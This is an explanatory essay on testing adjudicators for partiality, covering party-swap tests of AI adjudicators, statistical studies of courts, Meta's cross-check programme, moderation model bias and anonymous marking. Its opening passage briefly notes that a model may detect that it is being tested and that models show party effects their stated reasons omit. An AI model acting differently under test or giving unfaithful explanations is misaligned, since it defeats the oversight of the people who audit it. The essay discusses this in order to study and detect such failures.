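The basic experiment works better on AI adjudicators than on human judges, but the standard for passing has to change. A statistically nonsignificant result may only mean that the system is noisy, and a significant effect may be too small to matter. The operator should publish the average effect with its confidence interval, the spread across case files and the refusal rate for each version, alongside results for facts that *should* change the decision. Someone other than the operator should set the equivalence margin, the largest difference that still counts as equal treatment, because a lenient margin makes the test easier to pass.

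A test result also applies only to the model, instructions and kind of decision that the tester examined. Rizner suggests that parties name a "model of record" in advance if they expect AI to help decide a dispute. That would let Marszałek check that the model deciding his case is the one that passed the test, although the operator would also have to keep the instructions the same.

A system can pass this test and still be partial in use. The tester may have left a fact off the list, the live files may differ from the test files, or the model may have detected the test. The written reasons do not guard against these failures, because models have repeatedly shown party effects that their explanations did not mention.

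## Records of real court decisions

Court records show what happened to real people, whereas a party-swap test shows how an adjudicator decides files that a tester has altered. No two people in the records differ in only one respect, so researchers need another way to separate the effect of who a party is from the effect of what the party did.

### Why a raw gap proves little

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, studied 595,186 cases in which New York City judges decided whether to release a defendant before trial. The judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of black defendants, a gap of 7.2 percentage points. But the black defendants were more likely to have missed a court date in the past year and to be charged with a violent crime. Bail judges should consider the risk that a defendant will abscond or offend again, so some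 gap could arise even if no judge responded to race.

Comparing defendants with similar records can adjust too little or too much for differences between them. It adjusts too little if the judge knows something important that the database leaves out. It adjusts too much if the police arrest black people more readily, because black defendants will then have longer records for the same conduct, and comparing people with equal records will hide part of the unfairness. When Arnold and colleagues compared cases from the same courts and times, the gap was 6.8 points, and adjusting for criminal history and the type of charge reduced it to 5.2. The reduction alone doesn't show whether the adjustment removed a legitimate difference or hid an unfair one. The same doubts apply to the 39 factors in the study that McCleskey's lawyers used.

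A raw comparison can also fail to show a gap between groups. *Access to Justice via Parole* examined 2,361 Israeli cases and found that minority prisoners had lower odds of release only after adjusting for other factors.

### Cases assigned by lottery

Many courts assign cases to judges at random, so each judge receives roughly the same mix of strong and weak cases, even in ways that nobody recorded. If one judge's results differ from a colleague's by more than chance would explain, the difference is due to the judges.

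*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) applied this reasoning to US asylum claims, including 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another in the same building granted it to 88%. If their caseloads were equivalent, the two judges would have disagreed about at least 83% of the applicants. Half of the Miami judges granted asylum to Colombians at a rate more than 50% above or below the court's average.

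Comparing rates in this way can only understate the disagreement, because two judges who each grant half of all claims might choose opposite halves. It also measures noise, since which judge hears a case is not a fact about a party. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that applicants with lawyers did much better, but courts don't assign lawyers at random, and lawyers may prefer stronger cases.

Later researchers have had far more data, but no better information about the merits of cases. In *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases*, Raman, Vera and Manna (2022) analysed nearly 6 million immigration proceedings. They attributed 58.54% of the variation in decisions to the political climate and differences between judges. They concluded that these matter more than the merits, but their data contained nothing about the merits of any claim. They treated claims as similar if the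 applicants shared a nationality, a court and a five-year period, which could put a threatened journalist and someone looking for work in the same group.

Researchers can partly check whether cases are assigned to judges at random by looking for judges who receive more cases of one kind than chance would explain. Mahari and Lera (2024), in *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, ran 18,355 such tests on US federal civil cases, and only 0.7% showed a departure from random assignment. Yet nearly 40% of the judges had a plaintiff win rate significantly different from the national average of about 25%. Some of that variation reflects where and when a judge worked, because cases are randomly assigned only within a court.

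### Racial gaps that vary between judges

Random assignment gives every judge a similar group of black defendants and a similar group of white defendants, though the two groups may still differ from each other. If all judges treat race in the same way, the gap in outcomes between the two groups should vary from judge to judge only by chance.

*Do Judges Vary in Their Treatment of Race?* (Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2012) tests its title question on about 34,000 felony cases before 70 judges in Cook County, Illinois. One of the researchers spent several days at the courthouse watching clerks type case numbers into a computer, which chose the judges. Overall, 51% of black defendants and 38% of white defendants went to prison or jail.

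To find out how much the racial gap would vary between judges by chance, the researchers ran 1,000 simulations in which they replaced each outcome with that of a random case from the same month with a defendant of the same race. This keeps the overall racial gap but removes any systematic difference between judges. In the real data, the gap was 18 percentage points larger for a judge near the top of the range (the 90th percentile) than for one near the bottom (the 10th). In the simulations, the average difference was 14 points.

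Chance alone would therefore produce most of the 18-point figure. If real and chance differences both follow bell curves, the real spread is about √(18² − 14²), or 11 points. That is still large, and on a related measure, so much variation would arise only about 1% of the time if judges did not really differ. Sentence lengths showed no such excess over chance.

The method has a serious blind spot, because 70 judges who were all equally prejudiced would show no excess variation. It can also raise a false alarm. Suppose 20% of white defendants and 40% of black defendants have committed serious offences, and two judges both ignore race:

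| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Jailed for a minor offence | 10% | 30% |
| Jailed for a serious offence | 90% | 50% |
| White defendants jailed | 26% | 34% |
| Black defendants jailed | 42% | 38% |
| Racial gap | 16 points | 4 points |

Judge X may have the larger gap only because she responds more strongly to the seriousness of the offence. Abrams and colleagues adjusted for broad categories of crime and still found more variation than chance would explain, though the evidence was weaker. But offences within a category also differ in seriousness, so this explanation remains possible.

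### Defendants with the same risk

Arnold and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing black and white defendants who pose the same risk. Bail suits their method because the judge has a narrow task, which is to release people unless they are likely to miss court or be arrested again. But nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released.

Because defendants are assigned to judges at random, all judges get similar caseloads. If one judge released everyone, the misconduct rate in each racial group would therefore show that group's average risk across all judges' caseloads. No judge does this, so the researchers estimated the averages by plotting misconduct against release rates for actual judges and extending the trend to a release rate of 100%.

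Suppose this gives an average risk of 20% for white defendants and 30% for black defendants, and a particular judge receives 100 of each.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 78 | 71 |
| Released and then missed court or were rearrested | 10 | 15 |
| Released, out of those who would behave | 68 of 80 (85%) | 56 of 70 (80%) |
| Released, out of those who would not | 10 of 20 (50%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

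The raw gap is 7 points. Among defendants who would behave, it is 5 points, and among the others it is zero. The average risk across both groups is 25%, so the gap for defendants with the same underlying conduct is

0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 0 = 3.75 points.

Applied to 268 New York judges, the method attributed 4.2 of the 6.8 points to unequal release rates for defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The other 2.6 points reflected differences in risk.

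The estimate depends on extending the trend correctly, although Arnold and colleagues got similar results when they extended it in several ways. It also includes more than irrelevant-party effects, because a judge who applies the same rule about criminal records to everyone can produce a gap if police practices have given one group longer records. When the researchers also adjusted for criminal history and type of crime, about 3.5 points remained, so those two factors probably explain only a small part of the gap. Risk is measured by rearrest, which is a police decision, so any bias in policing affects the measure.

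### Judges who share a defendant's identity

*In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary* (Ash, Asher and colleagues, 2023) examined whether judges favour people like themselves, using over 5 million Indian criminal cases from 2010 to 2018. In most of the courts, fixed rules rather than a lottery sent each police station's charges to a particular courtroom, and judges rotated through the courtrooms. Long delays made it hard to predict which judge would be sitting when a case was first heard. A program inferred each person's religion and gender from their name, with about 97% accuracy.

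For religion, the measure amounts to

(Muslim judges' acquittal rate for Muslims − their rate for non-Muslims) − (non-Muslim judges' rate for Muslims − their rate for non-Muslims).

Subtracting one gap from the other removes any difference between the two groups of defendants that affects all judges equally. The result was almost exactly zero for both gender and religion. Ash and colleagues could rule out an advantage of more than 0.6 percentage points from sharing the judge's gender or religion, whereas similar studies elsewhere had often found advantages of 5 to 20 points. Defendants who shared an uncommon surname with the judge, a possible sign of shared caste, did benefit, but there were few of them.

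This is strong evidence against favouritism towards a judge's own group, but much weaker evidence against prejudice in general. If Muslim and non-Muslim judges alike acquitted 16% of Muslims and 18% of equally innocent non-Muslims, the measure would be −2 − (−2) = 0. Ash and colleagues also found signs that earlier studies with null results had gone unpublished, so the large effects reported in other studies may be exaggerated.

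### The hungry judges

In 2011, Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso published a study of 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. Prisoners won about 65% of cases heard at the start of a session. Their success rate fell almost to zero by the end, then returned to about 65% after the judges took a food break. The study became a famous example of hunger or fatigue deciding cases.

That conclusion holds only if the order of the cases was unrelated to their strength. The researchers had checked that the gravity of the offence, previous imprisonment, time served and rehabilitation plans did not explain the pattern. Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* reports that Rachlinski, who had run experiments on judges, still suspected a hidden order. Levav answered that the secretary of the proceedings had confirmed the order was arbitrary.

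Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard then interviewed people involved in the hearings. They learned that a board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before it took a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. These prisoners accounted for about a third of the cases and won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with a lawyer. Success rates would therefore have fallen during each session even if the judges had never tired.

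Representation alone probably doesn't explain a fall from 65% to almost nothing, and Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they took representation into account. In 2016 the psychologist Andreas Glöckner suggested another possible cause. Favourable rulings took longer, so a judge who avoided starting a long case just before a break would leave mostly quick refusals for the end. His simulations suggested that such planning could account for much of the apparent effect. Later researchers found a similar but weaker pattern, so fatigue may still play some part. The original checks could detect only differences that somebody had thought to record, and the secretary may sincerely have believed that the usual order of cases was arbitrary.

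### The outcome test and its flaw

The *outcome test*, usually credited to the economist Gary Becker, uses what happens after a decision. If a judge accepts less risk when releasing people from group B than from group A, the people she releases from group B should reoffend less often. The researcher needs only the reoffending rates, not everything the judge knew.

The flaw is that those rates depend on the whole range of risks in each group as well as on the judge's standard. Suppose a judge releases all defendants with a risk below 40%. Half of group A have a risk of 5% and half have a risk of 35%, while in group B the halves have risks of 5% and 15%. She releases everyone, and the reoffending rates are

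A: (5 + 35)/2 = 20%

B: (5 + 15)/2 = 10%.

The test suggests that she was stricter with group B, though she applied one rule to both.

The test can also miss real bias. Suppose group B is instead divided equally between people with risks of 5%, 15% and 40%, and the judge makes an exception to release those at 40%, but detains anyone from group A with the same risk. Both groups then reoffend at a rate of 20%, so she passes the test despite favouring group B.

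The risk that matters is that of the *marginal* defendants, those whom the judge only just released. Randomly assigning cases to judges can help to identify them. If a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and 9 reoffend, and a lenient judge releases 70 of an equivalent 100 and 13 reoffend, the ten additional releases account for four more reoffenders, a marginal risk of 40%. A researcher can calculate this for each racial group. The calculation assumes that the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, which may be false if they judge danger differently.

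Even a correct marginal test doesn't detect every kind of discrimination. A judge might use race to predict risk and be right on average. The marginal defendants from both groups would then pose the same risk, so she would pass the test, even though the law forbids bail judges to use race this way. Arnold and colleagues found evidence of both this *statistical discrimination* and racial bias in New York.

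### Machine learning on Canadian refugee decisions

Researchers have also used machine learning to look for unfairness in court records. Barale and colleagues applied three methods to 59,112 Canadian refugee decisions from 1996 to 2022, and the methods gave conflicting results about what mattered.

The simplest analysis compared claimants' success rates. The average was about 26%, but rates ranged from 0% to 100% between judges, and were 20% for women and 12.2% for LGBTQ claimants. The researchers then closely examined 592 decisions by six judges, three with very low grant rates and three with high ones. Cases involving LGBTQ claimants or children went disproportionately to the low-granting judges, which suggests that assignment was not random. The judges' grant rates therefore cannot be compared as if their caseloads were equivalent.

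For the second method, a language model converted each decision into numbers representing its meaning, and a program sorted the decisions into two clusters of similar texts. Claimants won 7.2% of the cases in one cluster and 40.6% in the other, but the clusters were not significantly related to the claimant's gender or the city and year of the hearing. The texts were the judges' own decisions, and refusals tend to dwell on whether the claimant was believable, so the program may have grouped cases together because they had the same outcome.

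In the third method, a program learned to predict outcomes from recorded features such as the hearing date, the judge and the legal grounds. It was right 79.1% of the time, but always predicting a refusal would have been right 72.9% of the time. The hearing date was the most useful feature. The claimants' personal characteristics contributed only 5.6% of the program's predictive power, despite the differences that the first method had found. A second program that read the full decisions was right 94.9% of the time, but those texts contain the judge's reasoning and sometimes practically state the result.

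Barale and colleagues conclude that none of these methods can distinguish unjust disparities from lawful discretion. A date might predict outcomes because judges became harsher, or because a war began and more claimants had good reason to flee. The dataset also includes only decisions the authorities released to the public, so its success rates may not be typical of Canadian refugee cases.

*The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) used prediction to study judges rather than parties. Zambrano thought it impractical to recruit French judges to decide the same custody case, so he trained a separate model on each judge's past rulings. The best scored 92.85 out of 100, compared with 82.63 for a model trained on many judges' rulings together. This suggests that judges have individual habits, but a model trained on one judge's rulings may also reflect the kinds of family that appear in that judge's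 court.

### Court-record methods for AI adjudicators

If one model decides every case with one prompt, researchers have no variation between judges to use. An operator can create some by assigning cases at random to different models or prompts. Suppose it splits 10,000 roof disputes between two prompts. Contractors with foreign names win 4 percentage points less often than others under one prompt and 12 points less often under the other. With a few thousand contractors in each group, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the model may respond more strongly to the merits under the second prompt, as Judge X did. The comparison also would not reveal a bias common to both prompts.

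Rerunning the same files with the names swapped would answer both doubts more directly, but random assignment is more useful where part of the process cannot be rerun. A human arbitrator who has revised one draft award cannot forget it and revise another for the same case, but the operator can randomly choose which model drafts each award and compare the final awards. The operator can also check whether one model's drafts lead more people to appeal. Parties should know about the experiment, and the operator should not include a model it already has reason to think is worse.

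The parole study shows how easily such an experiment can go wrong. If software sends long files to a more expensive model, or retries a case after a refusal, the versions no longer receive equivalent cases. The operator should assign each case to a version at random and log the assignment, the model, the prompt, every retry and any human change. The operator should also record facts that might affect the result, including whether each party had a lawyer. Machine learning can be used to search these logs for patterns worth testing, but it cannot determine whether a pattern is unfair.

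Even apart from their statistical flaw, outcome tests mostly fail for AI adjudicators because they need a later fact to check the decision against. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, note that reoffending provides a fairly clear benchmark, while the right amount of damages is intrinsically hard to measure. If an adjudicator finds that Marszałek's repair will keep the rain out, the next winter will provide some evidence. But no later event will show whether £6,500 was a fair award or an essay deserved 62 marks. A successful appeal just adds another opinion, and appeals cover only the cases of people who chose to appeal.

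## Content moderation

A large social media platform decides more cases than any court. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created and funds the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that reviews its moderation. When the Board examined the company, Meta was attempting about 100 million enforcement actions a day. The Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* (2022) points out that even 99% accuracy would leave a million mistakes a day. If a person spent 30 seconds on each decision, Meta would need over 100,000 people working eight-hour shifts, so software has to make most of the decisions alone.

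### From post to appeal

Suppose the customer in the roof dispute posts "Poles are thieves" on Facebook, and Marszałek reports it. The customer is the *author*, Poles are the *target*, and Marszałek is both the *reporter* and one of the people targeted.

Software usually examines a post before anyone reports it. A *classifier*, a model trained on posts that people have labelled, gives the post a score for each kind of violation. A platform might remove anything that scores above 0.95 for hate speech, send anything between 0.6 and 0.95 to a human reviewer, and leave the rest up. A language model can do the same job with the written rule in its prompt, so the platform can change the rule by editing the prompt instead of labelling new examples.

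Meta says in *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* that its technology finds the vast majority of the violating content it removes before any user reports it. More recently, Meta has described a company-wide shift from automated detection towards user reports. Human reviewers take the harder cases and prioritise posts that are spreading quickly or may do serious harm. Meta can delete a post, cover it with a warning screen or restrict the author's account. People who post or report content can often ask for another review, and some cases go to the Oversight Board or, in the European Union, to an independent dispute body.

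Platforms also store images that reviewers have judged to break the rules, and automatically remove copies. This treats like cases alike, but it also repeats any mistake. In 2022 the Oversight Board reviewed a cartoon about police violence in Colombia that Meta had wrongly added to such a store. Of the 215 people who appealed against the resulting removals, 98% won, yet Meta left the cartoon in the store until the case reached the Board. Meta now pauses removals when a stored image matches an unusually large number of posts, so that someone can check the image.

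### Whose identity counts

In a 2024 case, the Board examined a version of Meta's hate-speech rule that forbids portraying people as criminals because of a protected characteristic, such as nationality. The rule prohibits "Poles are thieves" but not "Roofers are thieves", because an occupation is not a protected characteristic. A tester should therefore expect a different decision after changing the target from Poles to roofers, but the same decision after changing it from Poles to Germans. Accusations against a country's soldiers or officials are harder to judge, and the Board asked Meta to exempt them when the author is really criticising the state.

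The author's fame is irrelevant to whether the post breaks this rule. "Poles are thieves" is the same attack whether a film star or a dissatisfied customer posts it. More people will see the star's post, which is a reason to review it sooner but not to judge it more leniently. Other facts about an author can matter, since a slur may be an insult from an outsider but a friendly greeting between members of the group.

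Fame can also bear on whether the public needs to see a post that breaks a rule, such as a threat by a head of government. The Oversight Board accepts an author's follower count as a rough guide to public interest, but not as the only reason for extra protection. A platform can keep this question separate from whether the post breaks the rule by deciding that first, before it considers any public-interest exception.

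### Cross-check

In 2013, Meta started the programme now called cross-check to avoid mistakenly removing posts by important accounts. Its staff kept lists of politicians, journalists, celebrities, advertisers and others, and until September 2020 most employees could add a name. By October 2021, according to Meta, the lists covered about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages.

In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal revealed how the programme worked, drawing on documents from a former employee, Frances Haugen. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes the Journal's account of a confidential internal review from 2019, which called the favouritism "not publicly defensible". Meta had already referred its suspension of Donald Trump to the Oversight Board without mentioning cross-check, and had described the programme only when the Board asked about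 special treatment. After the Journal's report, Meta asked the Board for advice.

When software or a reviewer decided that an ordinary user's post broke a rule, Meta normally removed it. A listed user's post stayed up while a regional team reviewed it. If that team also found a violation, the post went to a second team, which could consider more context and make exceptions. Difficult cases then went to policy, communications and legal staff, and occasionally to company leaders. Reviewers at any stage could end the process by finding the post acceptable, but the regional team could not remove it.

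Suppose each reviewer is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and a listed author's post stays up if any reviewer clears it. If software has wrongly flagged the post, two further reviews will save it 99% of the time. But a post that breaks the rules also has a 19% chance of staying up after two reviews, and a 34% chance after four. If the same software flags an ordinary author's post, it might come down with no further review.

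The delay itself benefited listed users, because posts get most of their views while they are new. Decisions on listed users' posts took more than five days on average, and about 12 days for users in the United States. One decision took 222 days. The Board recounts press reports that the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, and that the images received 56 million views before Meta removed them more than a day later. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. It told the Board that it had removed the content but had not applied the normal penalty of disabling his account.

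Meta had described cross-check as a protection for journalists and vulnerable groups, but the Board found that it served business interests more directly. When deciding whom to list, Meta considered how senior an executive would have to deal with a mistake. The United States and Canada accounted for 42% of the content reviewed through the lists but only 9% of Facebook's monthly users. Meta gave the Board no evidence that cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. Its main measure, how often reviewers overturned the initial decision, varied between 30% and 90%.

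The lists also harmed people who were not on them. In 2021 Meta began adding a second kind of review, open to any user, for posts that its software had probably flagged by mistake. Reviewers found that 70% to 80% of the posts they checked broke no rule. But they gave priority to listed accounts, and Meta removed ordinary users' posts that nobody had reviewed within two to four days, though many of those probably broke no rule either.

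Meta told the public that the same policies applied to everyone. The written rules were the same, but only some authors could count on reaching a reviewer with the power to apply all of them. A test that swapped the author's name on a file and had one reviewer decide it would have missed this irrelevant-party effect, because the name determined which reviewers saw the file.

### What Meta changed

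The Board made 32 recommendations. It wanted Meta to separate accounts that need protection for human-rights reasons from those of business partners, publish the criteria for both, and let people apply. It also asked Meta to hide seriously harmful posts during review, clear the backlog, and publicly label the politicians and business partners on the lists.

Meta agreed to 11 recommendations in full and 15 in part, promised to assess one and declined five. It refused to publish how many views harmful posts had received because removal was delayed. It also rejected public labels and an application process, arguing that they would help people attack listed accounts or manipulate the system. The security argument is plausible for a dissident, but much weaker for a government ministry or a large advertiser.

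The Oversight Board has since reported that Meta cleared the backlogs and cut a list of enforcement exemptions by more than half. In its update for the second half of 2025, Meta reports on ten of the recommendations and counts two as complete, one on auditing the lists and one on using overturn rates. Software now picks out some listed accounts that often break the rules, for staff to consider removing from the programme. Meta still had not published the performance figures that the Board requested. It had also moved from partly accepting the recommendation to separate human-rights and business lists to "assessing feasibility".

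Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* says the company asked the Board in March 2025 how to extend cross-check to more users. Extending the programme could make it fairer if Meta hires enough reviewers, but otherwise more posts will wait in the same queue.

### Dialect and target groups

In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues studied collections of tweets used to train classifiers, and estimated from each tweet's wording whether it was in African American English. Classifiers trained on one collection wrongly marked almost half of the inoffensive tweets in that dialect as offensive, compared with about 9% of those in English associated with white Americans. The labels people had given the tweets were part of the problem. In an experiment, people were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect or its author's likely race. Those classifiers are now obsolete, but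 dialect can still act as a proxy for race in newer systems.

Later audits have looked more closely at the groups that posts target. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services with about five million queries. The services often treated the mere mention of a group, such as the word "black", as a sign of hate. They flagged too many posts that used reclaimed slurs or argued against hatred, and missed hatred expressed in coded language. Members of a group can therefore lose their own posts while attacks on them stay up. An audit that averaged the two error rates for each group could miss this.

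In *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025), Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes compared seven systems: four general language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three dedicated moderation tools from OpenAI, Mistral and Google. They combined 125 groups with various phrases to generate more than 1.3 million sentences, a factorial design like those used to study human judges. The systems often gave the same sentence very different scores. They agreed more about groups defined by race, gender or sexual orientation than about those defined by class, education or personal interests. Some treated a slur as harmful in any sentence, while others gave more weight to context.

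Part of this disagreement may be about what the rule should cover. One company may want its hate-speech policy to protect poor people, and another may not, so neither system is necessarily wrong. Giving every language model the same written policy would help separate differences in the rule from mistakes in applying it. The study also used artificial sentences, and companies have since replaced the models it tested, so it gives platforms a better reason to compare systems than to choose a particular one.

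*xList-Hate* (2026) also reports that language models often disagree markedly about the same content, and proposes a checklist for detecting hate speech. A checklist could help with party neutrality. If one item covers whether the rule protects the target and another covers what the author accuses the target of, a tester can check that changing the target from Poles to Germans affects neither answer.

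### Equally accurate models that disagree

Equally accurate moderation models, like two versions of an AI adjudicator, can disagree because they make different mistakes. If ten models were each wrong about a different 3% of posts, the decision on 30% of posts would depend on which model the platform happened to install.

In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained language models to detect toxic posts, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. The resulting models were about equally accurate, but the decision on roughly 30% of posts could change with the seed. That figure includes every post on which any of the models disagreed, so two models chosen at random would disagree less often.

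The models sometimes disagreed about posts that human labellers had judged unanimously, so hard cases don't fully explain the disagreement. Posts that mentioned LGBTQ topics were also more likely to receive conflicting decisions than posts labelled as hostile to women or to men. Noise can therefore be a problem of equal treatment even if it doesn't make removal more likely for any group.

A noise audit of the live system might not reveal any of this, because the installed model may give the same answer to the same post every time. The chance event happened earlier, during training. If an equally good model would have kept up a post that this one removed, the platform can still point to a rule, but it cannot explain why this model's interpretation of the rule should prevail over the other's. Gomez and colleagues compare such decisions to a judge flipping a coin. The comparison fits posts on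 which good models give different answers, but not easy posts. A single random seed can also harm the same author repeatedly if the resulting model misinterprets a phrase she often uses.

A platform can train several versions of its moderation model and compare their decisions to find posts on which they disagree. It can then send those posts to a person for review, or put them behind a warning screen instead of removing them while they wait.

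### Appeals in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, gives people who post content and people who report it several ways to challenge a platform's decision. A platform that restricts a post must normally send its author a *statement of reasons*. The statement must identify the rule and facts the platform relied on, disclose any use of automated means, and explain how to object. All but the smallest platforms must also accept free complaints about a decision for at least six months, and may not leave the outcome to software alone. The user can then take the dispute to an outside body of their choice, certified by a national regulator. The platform must cooperate with that body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision.

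According to European Commission figures reported in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026), users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them.

Outside bodies have higher reversal rates, but default decisions can inflate them. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers 10,285 decisions by one such body between April 2025 and March 2026. The Centre reviewed the content in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. In the other 7,378, the platform didn't supply the content, so the Centre found for the user by default. Users therefore won 88% of all cases, but four-fifths of those wins show only that the platform didn't supply the content.

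The Centre overturned 52% of the removals it reviewed, 63% of the decisions to leave content up and 35% of the account suspensions. For hate speech, it overturned 70% of decisions to leave a post up and 45% of removals. That might mean that platforms are too tolerant of hatred, or that organisations that report hate speech are good at choosing strong cases.

Reversal rates cannot settle such questions, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose two platforms each remove a million posts, and every appeal reaches the right answer:

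| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Appeals against wrong removals | 15,000 (30%) | 30,000 (30%) |
| Appeals against correct removals | 9,500 (1%) | 90,000 (10%) |
| Reversal rate on appeal | 61% | 25% |

A platform can make twice as many mistakes as another and still reverse a much smaller share of the decisions users appeal, if its users appeal more readily when they have no case. To measure its error rate, a platform needs a random sample of all its decisions, including posts that it left up and nobody reported. Independent reviewers should judge the sample without seeing the original decisions. If 5% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 10,000 will usually give an estimate within about 0.4 percentage points of the true rate, not counting the reviewers' own mistakes.

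The outside bodies also need scrutiny. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*, Appeals Centre Europe began with a grant from the Meta-funded trust that administers the Oversight Board. Users also choose which body hears their dispute, while platforms bear most of the cost, so a body that wants more cases has some reason to please users. Neither fact proves bias, but regulators could check for it by giving the same sample of disputes to several bodies.

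### Court methods for short decisions

The experimental methods work better for moderation than for courts. A platform can take recent posts, change the author's name, dialect or number of followers, and analyse the results with the same statistics as party-swap tests. It should run each version through the whole process, including the choice of reviewer, since cross-check's favouritism began with that choice. It should also swap the group that a post targets, but expect equal decisions only when the rule protects both groups equally. The outcome test cannot be used here, because no later event can show whether a post was hateful.

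The duty to explain a change of position is especially important where rules change often, so the platform should also record which version of the rule decided each case. It may remove an old post under a new rule but, as in the Fox dispute, should not penalise the author.

Precedent has to change more, because nobody could distinguish millions of earlier removals one by one, and the platform will have made many of them under rules it has since replaced. A few thousand worked examples, each tied to the current wording of the rules, would be more useful. The platform can rerun them before every update and check that only the intended decisions change. Impartiality rules also need adapting, because the platform profits from some of the accounts it judges. Staff who manage advertiser relations should have no say in whether an advertiser's post stays up.

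Platforms make too many decisions to hold a hearing before each one. Removing a post before hearing from its author is defensible when delay could do harm, but an account suspension can deprive someone of income, so a person should normally review it beforehand. Individuals still need appeals as a remedy, but finding errors requires random sampling of decisions. The right to an outside appeal depends on access to the evidence. A platform should have to preserve the post and the record of its decision, and face a penalty if it doesn't send them to the body hearing the dispute.

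## Anonymous marking and AI grading

Cross-check could favour famous authors only because Meta's system knew whose post it was handling. Examiners often avoid that problem by hiding who wrote the work. *Blinding* means removing facts about a party from the file before the adjudicator sees it, so the adjudicator cannot respond to those facts, even unconsciously.

Suppose Marszałek's daughter Zofia sits a history exam. The university's registry gives her the candidate number 4471, and the examiner marks her script without seeing the list of names. The registry matches the number to her name afterwards. But the script still contains her handwriting, her phrasing and perhaps a remark about her grandmother's childhood in Kraków.

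### Anonymous marking by people

Britain's National Union of Students campaigned for anonymous marking in 2008, pointing out that black students received lower marks than white students. Enhancement Themes' *Nameless and blameless* contrasts that campaign with two British studies. One found no significant relationship between students' gender or ethnicity and their results, whether or not the marking was anonymous. The other examined about 30,000 assessment records from 12 years and found that anonymity did little to reduce the gaps between groups.

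Those gaps may have come from unequal schooling and not from the markers. But students' work also changes from year to year, so comparing marks before and after a change of policy is an imprecise test. It is better to have two people mark the same script, one of whom knows the student. The economist Björn Tyrefors Hinnerich and his colleagues did this with Swedish national tests. Their measure was

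(teacher's mark − blind mark, for pupils of Swedish background) − (teacher's mark − blind mark, for pupils of foreign background).

Teachers marked their own pupils more generously than blind markers did, and pupils of Swedish background gained about a fifth of a standard deviation more from this than other pupils did. The same method showed no discrimination against boys. Anonymity can therefore remove bias where markers have it.

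### Race-blind charging

Prosecutors usually decide whether to charge a suspect by relying on a police report, which can reveal race through names and other details. In *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021) describe software they built for a large American district attorney's office to hide these clues. It removes explicit mentions of race, hair and eye colour, people's names, places, and the names of officers whose usual beat a prosecutor might remember. It replaces them with labels such as "[Victim 1]" so that the prosecutor can still follow who did what. It leaves in the suspect's sex and age and the proposed charges.

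The prosecutor makes a provisional decision from the redacted report. A day or two later, the same prosecutor sees the full file, including any photographs and video, and makes the final decision. If it differs from the provisional one, the prosecutor has to explain why in writing.

To measure how much information about race remained, the researchers tested how well people and programs could tell which cases involved a black suspect. On their scale, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

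| Who guessed, and from what | Score |
|---|---|
| Program, from the alleged crime alone | 0.63 |
| Person, from the redacted report | 0.65 to 0.70 |
| Program, from the redacted report | 0.75 |
| Program, from the full report without the race field | 0.92 |

The charge itself gives some indication of race, but prosecutors need to see the charge. The program also detected clues in the redacted text that the human reader missed, so redaction that works well enough for people may not be enough for a model.

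In a pilot of about 400 cases, the redaction made no clear difference to how often prosecutors charged suspects of any race. The researchers had expected this because they had found little sign of racial bias in the office's earlier decisions. Race could also still affect many decisions at the second stage, since prosecutors reversed their provisional decision in 144 of 416 cases (35%) after seeing the full file. Most of those reversals were probably responses to new evidence, but the design doesn't show how many.

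The California Legislature has since required prosecutors' offices to redact case files themselves and conduct a first review of the redacted versions, starting in January 2025. Arnold Ventures' *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors' Decisions Race-Blind?* warns that removing information may have unintended consequences, and describes plans for a randomised trial in up to a dozen offices.

### Facts that judges try to ignore

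Blinding isn't always possible in court, because a judge usually has to read a document to decide whether it is admissible. If it is inadmissible, the law relies on the judge to disregard it. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) tested whether judges can do this in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, using vignettes in which only some of the judges saw the inadmissible information.

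In one experiment, judges considered the case of a teacher who lost his arm after a delivery truck hit him. Judges who were given no figure awarded him $808,000 on average. Those who knew that his lawyer had demanded $10 million in settlement talks awarded an average of $2.21 million, although they had read a reminder that the talks were inadmissible. In a separate comparison, a demand of only $175,000 reduced the average award from about $1.4 million to $612,000.

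In another vignette, a consultant claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer's credit. Judges given only this information ruled for him 55.6% of the time. Other judges also heard a tape on which he admitted to his lawyer that he had never asked for the credit. Those who ruled the tape confidential and therefore inadmissible found for him only 29.2% of the time. One judge added a "recuse self" option to the questionnaire and chose it.

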